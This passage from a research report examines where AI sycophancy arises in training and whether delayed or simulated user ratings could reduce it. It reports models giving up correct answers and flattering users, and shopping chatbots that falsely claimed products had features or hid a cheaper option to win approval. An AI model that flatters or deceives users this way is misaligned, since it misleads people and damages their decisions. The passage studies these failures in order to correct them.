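Because only the rubric differed within each pair, this is direct evidence that rewarding agreeable answers makes a model agree when it shouldn't. It does not show how often this happens by accident. The researchers had chosen values likely to produce the effect, and when they tested 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

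In the same experiment, a model trained with a neutral judge wrongly agreed 37.9% of the time. Changing the rubric moved that figure by only a few points, so most of the wrong agreement must have come from something other than the rubric.

### How much agreement comes before preference training

Developers usually build an assistant in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The resulting base model can continue a document but isn't yet an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example requests with good answers. Preference-based training usually comes next. If approval is the main cause of sycophancy, this last stage should produce most of it.

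Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this with SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three models whose developers released a copy from each training stage. They measured how often each copy gave up a correct answer when the user objected, how often it sided with an opinion the user had stated, and how far it protected the user's self-image when giving personal advice. Each cell below gives the sycophancy scores, in percent, for the base model, after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training, in that order.

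| | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 65.9 → 53.4 → 48.0 | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Sides with a stated opinion | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.8 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 81.8 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protects self-image | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.2 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, lowered it in four others, and left it unchanged in one. Across all nine, the average change was an increase of only 0.3 points. The largest increases came earlier, when supervised fine-tuning raised the self-image score by 27 to 35 points. A later stage rewarded OLMo 3 for answers a computer can check, such as solutions to maths problems, without involving anyone's approval. That stage also raised the model's agreement with stated opinions by almost 12 points.

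Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, and measured how strongly different training examples produced it. On average, supervised and preference examples scored about the same, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many supervised examples. The measure may pick up cheerfulness as well as agreement, since the highest-scoring examples often contained words such as "pleased" and "glad". In all three models, the preferred answers in the preference data scored higher than the rejected ones. So even these preferences leaned towards agreement, although training on them did not consistently raise the test scores.

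Human approval could still be an indirect cause. Much of the supervised data consists of answers written by leading commercial models, which had already been through preference training. If those models had learned to please people, the smaller models may have learned the same behavior from their answers. Yang and colleagues could not check this because the companies don't publish how they train their models. All three models are also small, and larger ones may behave differently.

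### Two kinds of giving way

Between them, earlier studies traced sycophancy to almost every stage of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that this is partly because the studies measured two different behaviours: agreeing with a claim the user includes in the question, such as "I think the answer is B", and abandoning an answer after the user objects to it. They tested for both in 13 versions of open models from five families, using multiple-choice questions.

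They also separated a claim's influence from how firmly the model held its answer. A model's lead is the logarithm of how many times more likely it considers its own answer than the one the user suggests. The push is how much of that lead the claim removes:

push = lead before the claim − lead after the claim

Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 80% and answer B a probability of 10%. The correct answer's lead, measured as the log of the ratio, is ln 8, or 2.08. If the user's claim that B is correct reduces this lead by 1.5, the model keeps its answer with a lead of 0.58. A model that starts at 60% and 30% has a lead of ln 2, or 0.69, so the same reduction makes it switch to B. Counting changed answers would make the first model look more independent, even though the claim influenced both equally.

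Claims in the question already influenced every base model, and a professor's claim had more influence than one from a stranger who was usually wrong. In 196 of 200 comparisons between a base model and its finished version, the same claim in a pair had the greater influence on both. The models seem to have learned this deference from ordinary text, where an expert's claim is often good evidence.

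The pattern was different when users objected to an answer. When the user said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers. Every version with further training gave way more often than its base model, including those with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. Preference training then reduced the behaviour in the Tülu 3 family and increased it in the OLMo 2 family. When the objection named another answer, several finished models, unlike someone weighing evidence, gave up the answers they held most firmly almost as readily as those they held loosely.

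These results seem to conflict with the first row of the previous table, where base models gave up correct answers more than half the time, but the two studies used different tests. Yang and colleagues let models write freely and followed simple objections with arguments and citations. Their base models often produced muddled text. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and read only the letter that the model chose. Both studies found that preference training can move sycophancy in either direction, and that the finished models' tendency to give in was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Neither study tested long conversations about personal decisions, and Yao and colleagues did not test models that reason before answering.

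### Whether preferences are to blame

Whether preferences cause sycophancy depends on what the model did before preference training and on whose preferences the developer used. Suppose that after supervised fine-tuning a model praises the flawed business plan 95% of the time and criticises it 5% of the time, and that raters prefer the criticism by 60 to 40. With a penalty weight of 0.2, preference training would raise the criticism's share to about 29%. The finished assistant would still praise the plan in most conversations, so someone who tested only that assistant might wrongly blame the raters, even though their preferences had made it more candid.

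A fairly candid model can also become sycophantic if its developer gives more weight to ratings from people who want agreement, as OpenAI believes it did with GPT-4o. OpenAI's account is compatible with the small average effects in the open models, because their developers used different preference data and did not add thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

Some sycophancy also arises after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 trained models a short profile of the user just before the question, and wrong agreement rose by an average of 7.0 points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. This result gives some support to OpenAI's suspicion that memory can make sycophancy worse, and changing the ratings alone might not fix the problem. The effect may be smaller in ordinary use, since the users were synthetic and the questions were designed to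 invite agreement.

The evidence that immediate ratings are an unreliable guard against sycophancy is stronger than the evidence that they are its main source. To measure their contribution, researchers could collect three sets of preferences for the same pairs of answers and train a copy of the same supervised fine-tuned model on each set. One set would come from the people who asked the questions, one from crowdworkers imagining they had asked them, and one from raters told beforehand which of the user's claims were false. Comparing the trained copies would show how much the choice of rater and instructions matters. Some of the pairs should include an answer that corrects the user, because otherwise raters would have no correction to reward.

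## Training on later judgments instead of immediate approval

Even raters who know which of a user's claims are false can only guess what the user will think of an answer after acting on it. Developers could also collect ratings later, once users have acted on the answers. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) suggests that this is uncommon because choices made within one session are easy to collect and train on, while developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes and would find it hard to turn them into frequent training signals.

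### Simulating what follows the advice

A developer who can't wait for real consequences can simulate them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping chatbots in this way. A simulated customer needs, say, a television with 8K resolution and has three to choose from. The chatbot can see every feature of each television, but the customer has to ask. Collecting one piece of feedback takes four steps:

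1. The customer asks the chatbot about the televisions.
2. The customer buys one or decides to buy nothing.
3. A language model acting as a "world model" simulates what follows. For example, the customer may find that the new television isn't 8K.
4. A rater who has seen both the conversation and the outcome compares the chatbots of two shops and picks the more satisfactory one.

Ordinary preference-based training leaves out the third step, so the rater has to predict how the purchase will turn out. The chatbot can influence that prediction. Liang and colleagues express the problem with two averages:

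foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(s | w) × EU(s, z)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as the television being 8K, and z is the user's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is the expected utility, or how well things should go for the user if the world is in state s and they act on z. Σ means summing over all possible states. The formulas differ only in whose probabilities they use. The foresight value uses b(s | z), the user's probability for each state after talking to the chatbot. The hindsight value uses P(s | w), the world model's probability for each state, based on the model's own information w.

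An assistant's answer can change z, and therefore b, but it can't change P if the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's information. Suppose success is worth 1 to the founder with the business plan, failure is worth −1, and not launching is worth 0. The world model gives the plan a 20% chance of success.

| Reply | Founder's belief in success | Decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
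|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism | 20% | does not launch | 0 | 0 |
| Praise | 90% | launches | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80 | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.60 |
| Stronger praise | 99% | launches | 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.60 |

A rater who relies on the founder's expectations scores praise above criticism, and stronger praise higher still. Once the rater sees the simulated outcome, criticism scores higher on average. Exaggerating the praise then gains nothing, even if the world model is inaccurate. For example, if the model gave the plan a 30% chance of success, launching would be worth −0.40 however strongly the assistant praised it.

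However, the formula does not reward honesty for its own sake. The founder's state of mind still determines whether they launch. If the world model gave a plan a 70% chance of success, launching would be worth 0.40, and a lie that persuaded a hesitant founder to launch would score as well as an honest argument that did so. A rater who notices the lie may mark it down, but nothing in the simulated outcome would reveal it.

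### What 200 shoppers thought before and after

Liang and colleagues gave each purchase a utility score. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something without the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television is $1,438 scores 0.77.

In tests with simulated customers and raters, a small model, Llama-2-7B, trained in the ordinary way averaged 0.97 for satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1, but −0.71 for utility. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With hindsight training, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but utility was higher, at 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model served as the world model instead of a much larger one.

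The researchers then tested two versions of another small model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people. Each person received a shopping requirement, questioned one version, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
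|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The ordinary chatbot led by 0.05 points in the first ratings, so a developer who chose by those ratings would pick it, though the lead is small enough to be chance. In the second ratings, given once people knew what they had bought, the hindsight-trained chatbot led by 1.06 points.

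Preference training would widen this contrast. If the ratings follow bell curves with the spreads that Liang and colleagues report, a random customer of the ordinary chatbot would give a higher rating than a random customer of the other one 51% of the time before learning the outcome and 29% of the time afterwards. Suppose a developer trains on choices in those proportions, with the penalty weight of 0.2 used earlier and a starting model that gives both kinds of answer equally often. The trained model would give the ordinary chatbot's kind of answer about 57% of the time if the choices matched the earlier ratings and about 1% of the time if they matched the later ones.

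Immediate ratings also became more informative when the chatbot was truthful. Customers of the hindsight-trained chatbot gave higher immediate ratings when they had made better purchases. The researchers found no reliable link between immediate ratings and purchase quality for the ordinary chatbot.

These results come from an easy case for simulation. Anyone can check whether a television is 8K, and the researchers told participants what to want. A world model used to advise someone on whether to leave a marriage would have to predict both what will happen and how the person will feel about it. The study took participants about five minutes, so the second rating shows the effect of learning an outcome, not the effect of time. The chatbots also ran on models from 2023 and 2024 that were far smaller than those behind current assistants.

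The raters in training were simulated too. To check them, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the simulated rater agreed with the majority on all ten. That is encouraging, but a rater that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it on all ten scenarios about one time in 20.

Liang and colleagues report a failure that is more worrying for an honesty target. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. A $950 dishwasher and a $770 one both had them, but the hindsight-trained chatbot said that the $950 one was the only option that met the requirement. This false claim led the customer to pay $180 too much. The dishwasher did have adjustable racks, and the simulated outcome covered only the product the customer bought, so the rater could not see that the chatbot had hidden a cheaper one. The researchers also tested a version that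 revealed everything about all the options, but people rarely get that much information in real life. For example, a founder who never hears about a longer pilot won't later complain that the assistant failed to suggest one.

### Asking real users again

Follow-up ratings from real users avoid the need for a simulator. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen et al., 2026) describes a browser extension that collects them. After a user talks with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about one of nine topics, such as travel or shopping, a pop-up prompts them to rate the conversation. If they later open an email that seems related, such as a booking confirmation, the extension displays the original exchange and a question about whether they would now rate it differently.

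Eight people used it for two weeks. They had 182 conversations on these topics and rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. Between the two ratings, trust fell in 32 conversations and rose in eight, while relevance fell in 36 and rose in 18. One participant repeated ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to colleagues and learned from one of them that the employer had repealed it, which a rating made during the conversation could not have reflected.

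The study is too small to show how ratings usually change. Trust was the only one of five measures whose average change was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and five independent tests would produce at least one such result about 23% of the time even if nothing had changed. More than two thirds of the conversations were about homework. The study shows that the method can work, but Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings. Neither did Luettgau and colleagues, who asked people about a chatbot's advice two to three weeks later.

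Ratings also vary for reasons unrelated to an answer's consequences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often form an opinion of an answer on the spot and may give a different one if asked again. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If a user gives an answer four stars today and three next month, the change may therefore not reflect anything they learned in between.

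### Predicting late outcomes from early signals

Online companies face a similar problem when they want to know whether a change will keep customers for a year but can test it for only two weeks. Many use surrogates, which are early measurements that stand in for a late outcome. A surrogate index combines several of them. The company first uses past customers to estimate μ(S, X), the average late outcome for people with early signals S and background characteristics X. It then applies that estimate to a new experiment:

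predicted long-term effect = average μ(S, X) with the new version − average μ(S, X) with the old version

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind this method. First, nothing unmeasured may influence both who gets the new version and how they fare. Random assignment ensures this. Second, the early signals must capture every way the new version affects the late outcome. Third, the link between early signals and late outcomes must be the same for past customers as for people in the experiment.

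An agreeable assistant could easily violate the last two assumptions. Suppose that 70% of past users who thanked the assistant still endorsed its advice a month later, compared with 50% of those who didn't thank it. A new version raises the share who say thanks from 40% to 60%, so the index predicts that later endorsement will rise from 58% to 62%. But if the extra thanks are a response to flattery, thanks may no longer predict later endorsement. If only half of all users endorse the new version's advice a month later, endorsement has fallen by eight points, although the index predicted a four-point rise. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a version in which short-term engagement rises and long-term retention falls.

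Experience at large companies suggests that such reversals are rare. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. At Netflix, for example, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months in 95% of 200 experiments. It was often hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early value of the outcome itself. An index can do better in some settings. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after the first month, an index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue, while a policy aimed directly at short-term revenue did not detectably improve on the status quo.

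But the exceptions are the cases that most resemble honesty. Sigerson and colleagues say reversals are more common when a company changes the quality of its content. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, people watched 0.5% less after three weeks but more after three months. Facebook removed some of its quality filters for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. Similarly, a candid assistant may look worse than a flattering one in a short test. The workshop participants concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and that a company needs at least a few to check whether its surrogates work.

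Surrogates can also fail once a company starts optimising them. One participant gave the example of a company that finds that users active on day seven tend to be active on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Day-seven activity would go up, but it would no longer predict much.

Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, used early signals to train Ash, a working chatbot that offers mental health support. Their model uses a conversation to predict 39 things the user might do, such as express an insight, complain, or return within a certain number of days. Each possible reply's score is a weighted sum of these predictions. In a live experiment, a version of Ash trained on a mixture of signals brought more users back than the existing version.

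In their tests with simulated users, rewarding only the predictions of return produced less than half the mixture's gain in expected return, because those predictions hardly differed from one reply to another. Rewarding only replies that users would agree with achieved 95% of the mixture's gain, so a company that looked only at expected return could hardly have told the two chatbots apart. But the simulated users wrote shorter messages to the chatbot trained on agreement and showed fewer signs of distress, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as people disclosing less rather than feeling better.

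Zhu and colleagues used return visits because symptom surveys burden users and too many people drop out. But coming back is different from endorsing the advice. A founder who visits every week for more encouragement would count as a success, while one who dropped the plan after hearing about the $30 loss and had nothing more to ask would count as a failure.

### Separating impulsive from considered preferences

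Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain mathematically why even a company that wants to please its users can misjudge what they want if it looks only at their behaviour. They compare such a company to a host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest emptied it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

In their model, a person scrolling through a feed has an impulsive self and a considered self. The considered self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Time spent elsewhere would be worth W per item. The impulsive self takes over after each item with probability p and moves on to the next one whatever the considered self wants. Provided that the person uses the service at all, the averages per session are:

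benefit to the considered self = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2, W is 1, q is 0.5 and p is 0. The average session lasts two items and has a benefit of 2. If the company improves its content so that q rises to two thirds, sessions grow to three items and the benefit rises to 3. If it instead makes the content harder to put down, so that p rises to 0.5, sessions also grow to three items but the benefit falls to 1. The company sees the same longer sessions in both cases.

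Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to tell the cases apart. A company could survey people after sessions of different lengths, or ask how much time they had wanted to spend. It could check whether fewer people choose to visit when sessions get longer. It could also insert a break and see who leaves, since people who still want more on reflection will probably continue. Kleinberg and colleagues base these suggestions on theory and don't test them on a platform.

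The model also needs adapting to apply to advice, because it concerns how long people stay, whereas the founder's conflict is between enjoying praise and wanting to know about the loss. In a comparable test, an assistant might pause after the praise and offer to give the strongest objection to the plan. If many users accept and then change their rating, the first rating probably reflected the impulsive self. The model assumes that the considered self is the one that counts, which is reasonable when someone is eating crisps but more debatable when someone has asked for comfort.

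### Asking first, reflecting and rebalancing

Three easier methods need neither a delay nor a simulator. The simplest is to ask users what kind of answer they want before they see one. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a considered self that can steer a service only by choosing whether to use it and in which mode. With a psychologist chatbot, for example, the considered self picks the mode and the impulsive self determines how long the conversation lasts. If the algorithm benefits from what holds the impulsive self's attention, the considered self may have to use the service less to change what it offers. Answering a direct question would be an easier way to steer.

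Some evidence suggests that people stand by such requests after getting the feedback. In the video-call experiment by Abi-Esber and colleagues, people valued feedback about as much after hearing it as before, though the experiment involved small faults and no AI. An assistant could ask a founder whether they want a general assessment or the hardest objections first, and use the answer to set the order and tone. It should report the $30 loss either way, because a founder can't knowingly decline a warning without some idea of what it is about.

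Another method is to make raters think further ahead. Kumar and colleagues did this by adding one question about long-term benefit. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a longer version, in which a language model talks with people about what they value before a system turns their preferences into a training signal. Reflection may make raters give more weight to the future, but it still relies on their foresight. A rater who doesn't know about the four-month pilot average will imagine the founder prospering no matter how far ahead they think.

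The last method, proposed by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, labels each user's claim in the training data as valid or invalid and then reweights the examples, so that a model doesn't learn a general habit of agreeing from the many cases in which agreement was right. They did not test this as a remedy. Their figures suggest that it could backfire in places, because Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement more strongly for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. Giving those invalid claims more weight would teach a model to agree more. A developer would also have to correct those votes or replace the raters.

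### A proposal for collecting two ratings

The methods above could complement one another in a single study. None of the studies described here has carried out the design proposed below.

Before answering, the assistant asks what the user wants advice for, such as making a decision or getting comfort, so that the answer can't influence the user's reply. The system then randomly assigns the user to a gentler or more critical version of the assistant. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) shows how written instructions can create such versions. Its direct assistant gets to the substance quickly and skips unnecessary praise, while its "soft-sycophantic" assistant opens with agreement, raises concerns tentatively and moves towards the user's view after pushback.

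Giving that sycophantic version to someone about to borrow $40,000 would be unethical, so both versions in the proposed study would report any serious flaw. The gentler one would mention it after the plan's strengths, while the more critical one would open with it, show the arithmetic and add the next most important objections. Researchers could use invented plans to test replies that omit a flaw, since nobody would lose money.

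Users rate the answer on a seven-point scale straight away and again after a month. At the second rating, they see the original exchange, say whether they acted on it and report what happened. Researchers record this outcome separately. They then model the change in each person's rating:

later rating − first rating = a + b × critical + c × decision + d × critical × decision + noise

"Critical" is 1 for the more critical version and 0 for the gentler one. "Decision" is 1 for people who wanted help with a decision and 0 for those who wanted comfort. The term d measures how much more the critical version gains over the month among people making a decision. Here are some invented averages:

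| Purpose and version | First rating | Rating after a month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision, gentler | 6.0 | 5.2 | −0.8 |
| Decision, more critical | 5.5 | 5.7 | +0.2 |
| Comfort, gentler | 6.1 | 5.9 | −0.2 |
| Comfort, more critical | 4.6 | 4.7 | +0.1 |

In this example a is −0.2, b is 0.3, c is −0.6 and d is 0.7. People making a decision rate the gentler version 0.5 points higher at first but 0.5 points lower a month later, so training on first ratings would teach the assistant to favor the version they later like less. Among people who wanted comfort, the critical version also gains relative to the gentler one, but it is still 1.2 points behind after a month. A developer who rewarded only the gain would give these users the version they like less. The training target should be the predicted later rating, which is the first rating plus the expected change. Once researchers have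 estimated that change, they can apply it to the much larger number of ratings that users give only once.

This correction is itself a surrogate, so researchers would have to keep collecting some second ratings to check it. They should also ask a random group to rate the answer again after a day, before most have acted on it, to measure how much ratings change with time alone.

People who don't answer the second survey would be a bigger problem than the cost of paying participants. If the critical version drives some users away, those who stay will make it look better than it is. Researchers would need to compare dropout between the versions and offer more money to a random sample of those who left. As for cost, if the changes in rating have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.5 requires about 1,130 people who answer both times. Gebreegziabher and colleagues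 paid each participant between $40 and $100, or roughly $5 to $11 per pair of ratings. At $10 a pair, the study would cost about $11,300, and a training set of 10,000 pairs would cost $100,000.

A month may also be too short a delay. The founder's pilot customers stayed for an average of four months. One month after launching, most of the new customers would still be paying, each would have brought in $15 of the $90 that they cost, and the business would look as the founder had planned. The second rating could then favour gentle treatment for the same reason as the first. Liang and colleagues prove that the possible error from looking only part of the way ahead shrinks with each further period. If every month matters 0.9 times as much as the one before, the error could still be 81% of its maximum after one month and 25% after a year. It would be better to ask users when they expect to know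 how the decision turned out and to follow up then. But a company that waits a year may have replaced the model by the time the ratings arrive.

Following up with people also means keeping a record that links them to a conversation that may be very private. Gebreegziabher and colleagues stored browsing histories on participants' own computers and asked permission to share only the history from between the two ratings. Three of the eight participants still wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses. The proposed study could avoid using browsing histories and keep the conversation on the user's device. The company would then receive only the two ratings, the stated purpose, the version and the reported outcome. This would protect users better but make it harder to work out why a rating changed.

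The hardest technical problem is credit assignment, which means working out which part of the assistant's behaviour contributed to a delayed result. During the month, the founder may talk to friends, lose a supplier or ask the assistant 40 more questions. Random assignment balances these outside events between the versions on average, so researchers can compare the versions even though they can't explain any one founder's rating. Each user should stay with the same version for every conversation about the decision, because otherwise their rating would reflect both. To learn whether the arithmetic, the order or the extra objections made the difference, researchers would need to vary each one separately.

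Finally, preference training usually needs a choice between two answers to the same request, and the founder can experience the consequences of only one. Researchers would have to train a model to predict the later rating of any answer, apply it to both answers and use the difference between the predicted ratings in place of a direct choice. The prediction for the answer the founder never received would be based entirely on what happened to other people with similar requests.

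## Evidence on whether later endorsement can be trusted

Training an assistant on ratings collected a month after it gives advice makes sense only if people judge advice better at that point than when they receive it. They know more by then, but their ratings may also reflect how things turned out or a wish to defend their decision, and the assistant may have changed what they want.

Suppose this time that the founder's plan is sound. The pilot customers stayed for two years, as the forecast assumes, and the assistant correctly says that the plan is a good bet with about a 20% chance of failing. The founder borrows the $40,000. Six months later the only supplier goes bankrupt and the business closes. The advice was still good, but the founder might rate it poorly in a follow-up survey because the business failed.

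### Blaming the advice for bad luck

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result gives no new information about how good the decision was. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, a good result added 0.70 points to the rating.

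The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no but still showed the bias, as did all four students who believed they had ignored the outcomes.

A physician might know something that the case description leaves out, so Baron and Hershey also used bets that depended on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, 40 people rated his decision to bet 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They rated his decision to take the $200 at 9.3 when they learned that the bet would have won, and at 15.1 when they learned that it would have lost.

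*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) replicated the bias in a much larger sample. Each of 692 people saw only one version of the bypass case, so nobody could compare the two results. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most of these people thought outcomes should count. Only 44 said outcomes should not count, and even they gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 against 0.96). Neither study included a version with no outcome, so they can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* (Damnjanović, Ilić and colleagues) added such a version to measure each shift separately.

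Founders have a better reason to judge by results than these participants did. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is fair evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. If a founder thinks an assistant is equally likely to be careful or careless, and careful advice fails 20% of the time while careless advice fails 50% of the time, one failure should raise the founder's estimate that the assistant is careless from 50% to 71%. Some drop in the rating is therefore reasonable, but a single score doesn't show how much of the drop is justified.

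With thousands of users, luck largely averages out, so a developer can compare two versions of an assistant even if every rating reflects luck. But averaging doesn't help when only one kind of advice can fail visibly. Suppose launching a business has an 80% chance of earning $30,000 and a 20% chance of losing $40,000, for an average gain of $16,000. Founders who launch rate the advice 6 out of 7 if they succeed and 2 if they fail, which averages 5.2. Founders whom the assistant talks out of launching earn nothing but never see what they missed, and they rate the advice 5.4. Training on these invented ratings would teach the assistant to discourage sound plans. The people who judged the roulette bets rated caution lower when they saw the missed prize, but founders who don't launch rarely see what they would have earned.

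### Misremembering what one expected

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning how something turned out, that it was more predictable than it was. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read a scenario, learned the outcome and estimated what probability they would have given that outcome had they not known it. Their estimates were higher than those of people who hadn't been told the outcome.

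The average effect of hindsight bias is modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a difference of 0.39 standard deviations. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an earlier analysis of 122 studies, reported a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's original experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 people and an effect of 0.60, and two failures. In one failure, Seda and colleagues (2025, *Hindsight Bias*) tested 431 people in Brazil and found an effect of 0.12. The two failures may not be independent, since both studies added measures of depression and their main results are described in almost the same words.

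People can also misremember their own expectations without thinking that the outcome was obvious. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes 12.6 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable after learning them, yet their memory of what they had expected moved 7.2 points towards what happened.

After the supplier's bankruptcy, the founder may therefore remember having doubts that the assistant dismissed. The same error can lead people to underrate an assistant's warning when it was right. A founder who ignored the warning about the $30 loss and then lost money may feel that they had partly known it all along.

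### Defending the choice one made

Other errors make people look back on their decisions too kindly. In *Misremembrance of Options Past*, Mather, Shafir and Johnson asked students to choose between two imaginary job candidates, blind dates or roommates, each with good and bad features. Between 5 and 45 minutes later, the students saw a list of features and said which option each had belonged to, or whether it was new.

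The researchers scored how far each student's answers favoured the chosen option, compared with other students' answers about the same pair. On average, answers favoured the chosen option by 0.22 standard deviations for job candidates and for dates, and by 0.35 and 0.44 in two groups that chose roommates. Students credited their choice with good features that belonged to the other option and, in some scenarios, with good features that had belonged to neither. This bias came mostly from good features, and students didn't consistently attribute bad ones to the rejected option.

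Advice falls somewhere between choosing for oneself and having someone else choose. Benney and Henkel (2006), in *The role of free choice in memory for past decisions*, let some people choose and assigned options to others. People who chose for themselves remembered their option favourably, and so did people who believed that someone had picked it in their best interest, based on their personality profile. Those who believed that the assignment was random showed no such bias. An assistant that says its advice is tailored to the user might therefore get higher ratings later, whether or not the tailoring improved the advice. People's memories also depend more on what they believe they chose than on what they actually chose. Henkel and Mather, in *Memory attributions for choices*, found that people who misremembered their choice favoured the option they thought they had picked.

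People may also come to like an option more because they chose it. In a 1956 experiment by Jack Brehm, women rated household products and then chose one of two to keep. When they rated the products again, they gave the chosen one a higher rating than before and the rejected one a lower rating. Brehm proposed that people justify a choice to themselves to reduce the discomfort of having given something up.

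In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that part of this pattern would appear even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose someone's true liking for a toaster is 7 and for a lamp is 5, but they carelessly rate both 6. They will probably choose the toaster, and their next ratings will probably be closer to 7 and 5. An experiment that year by Tali Sharot and colleagues avoided this problem by having people make a "choice" between holiday destinations they could not see. People still rated a destination higher once they believed they had picked it, but not when a computer had picked it for them.

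These effects would raise later ratings of advice that people followed, including bad advice. A founder who pursued the flawed plan because of praise might remember its clear prose and sound research but forget the pilot figures. The experiments used hypothetical or minor choices and short delays, so they don't show how strongly a person would defend taking a $40,000 loan months later. There is also no reason to expect self-justification to cancel outcome bias, since each could dominate in different people.

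### Who answers the follow-up

Suppose 100 people act on an assistant's advice, and a month later 60 are content and 40 regret it. Half of the contented people answer the developer's survey. Only a tenth of those with regrets do, perhaps because they have stopped using the assistant or don't want to think about the decision. The developer receives 30 favourable ratings and four unfavourable ones, so the survey shows 88% endorsement when the true figure is 60%.

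If a tenth of the contented people and half of the regretful ones had replied, the survey would have found 23% contented. Nobody can tell from the replies alone whether the survey's figure is too high or too low. Because 66 people didn't reply, the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 96%, given 34 replies like the ones above. Surveying a million users wouldn't help if they replied at the same rates, because the result would still be 88%.

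Researchers can correct the error by paying a random sample of the silent people to reply, as in the study proposed earlier. If they pick 22 of the 66 and all reply, about ten should be content. Each of those ten represents three silent people, so the estimate becomes 30 + 3 × 10, or 60 out of 100. In practice, some people will refuse at any price. The UK trial largely avoided this problem because nearly all its participants returned for the second survey.

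Even if everyone replied, some people would be content only because they never learned the advice was false, like the Claude users who adopted false beliefs and rated those conversations highly.

### Advice that changes the standard

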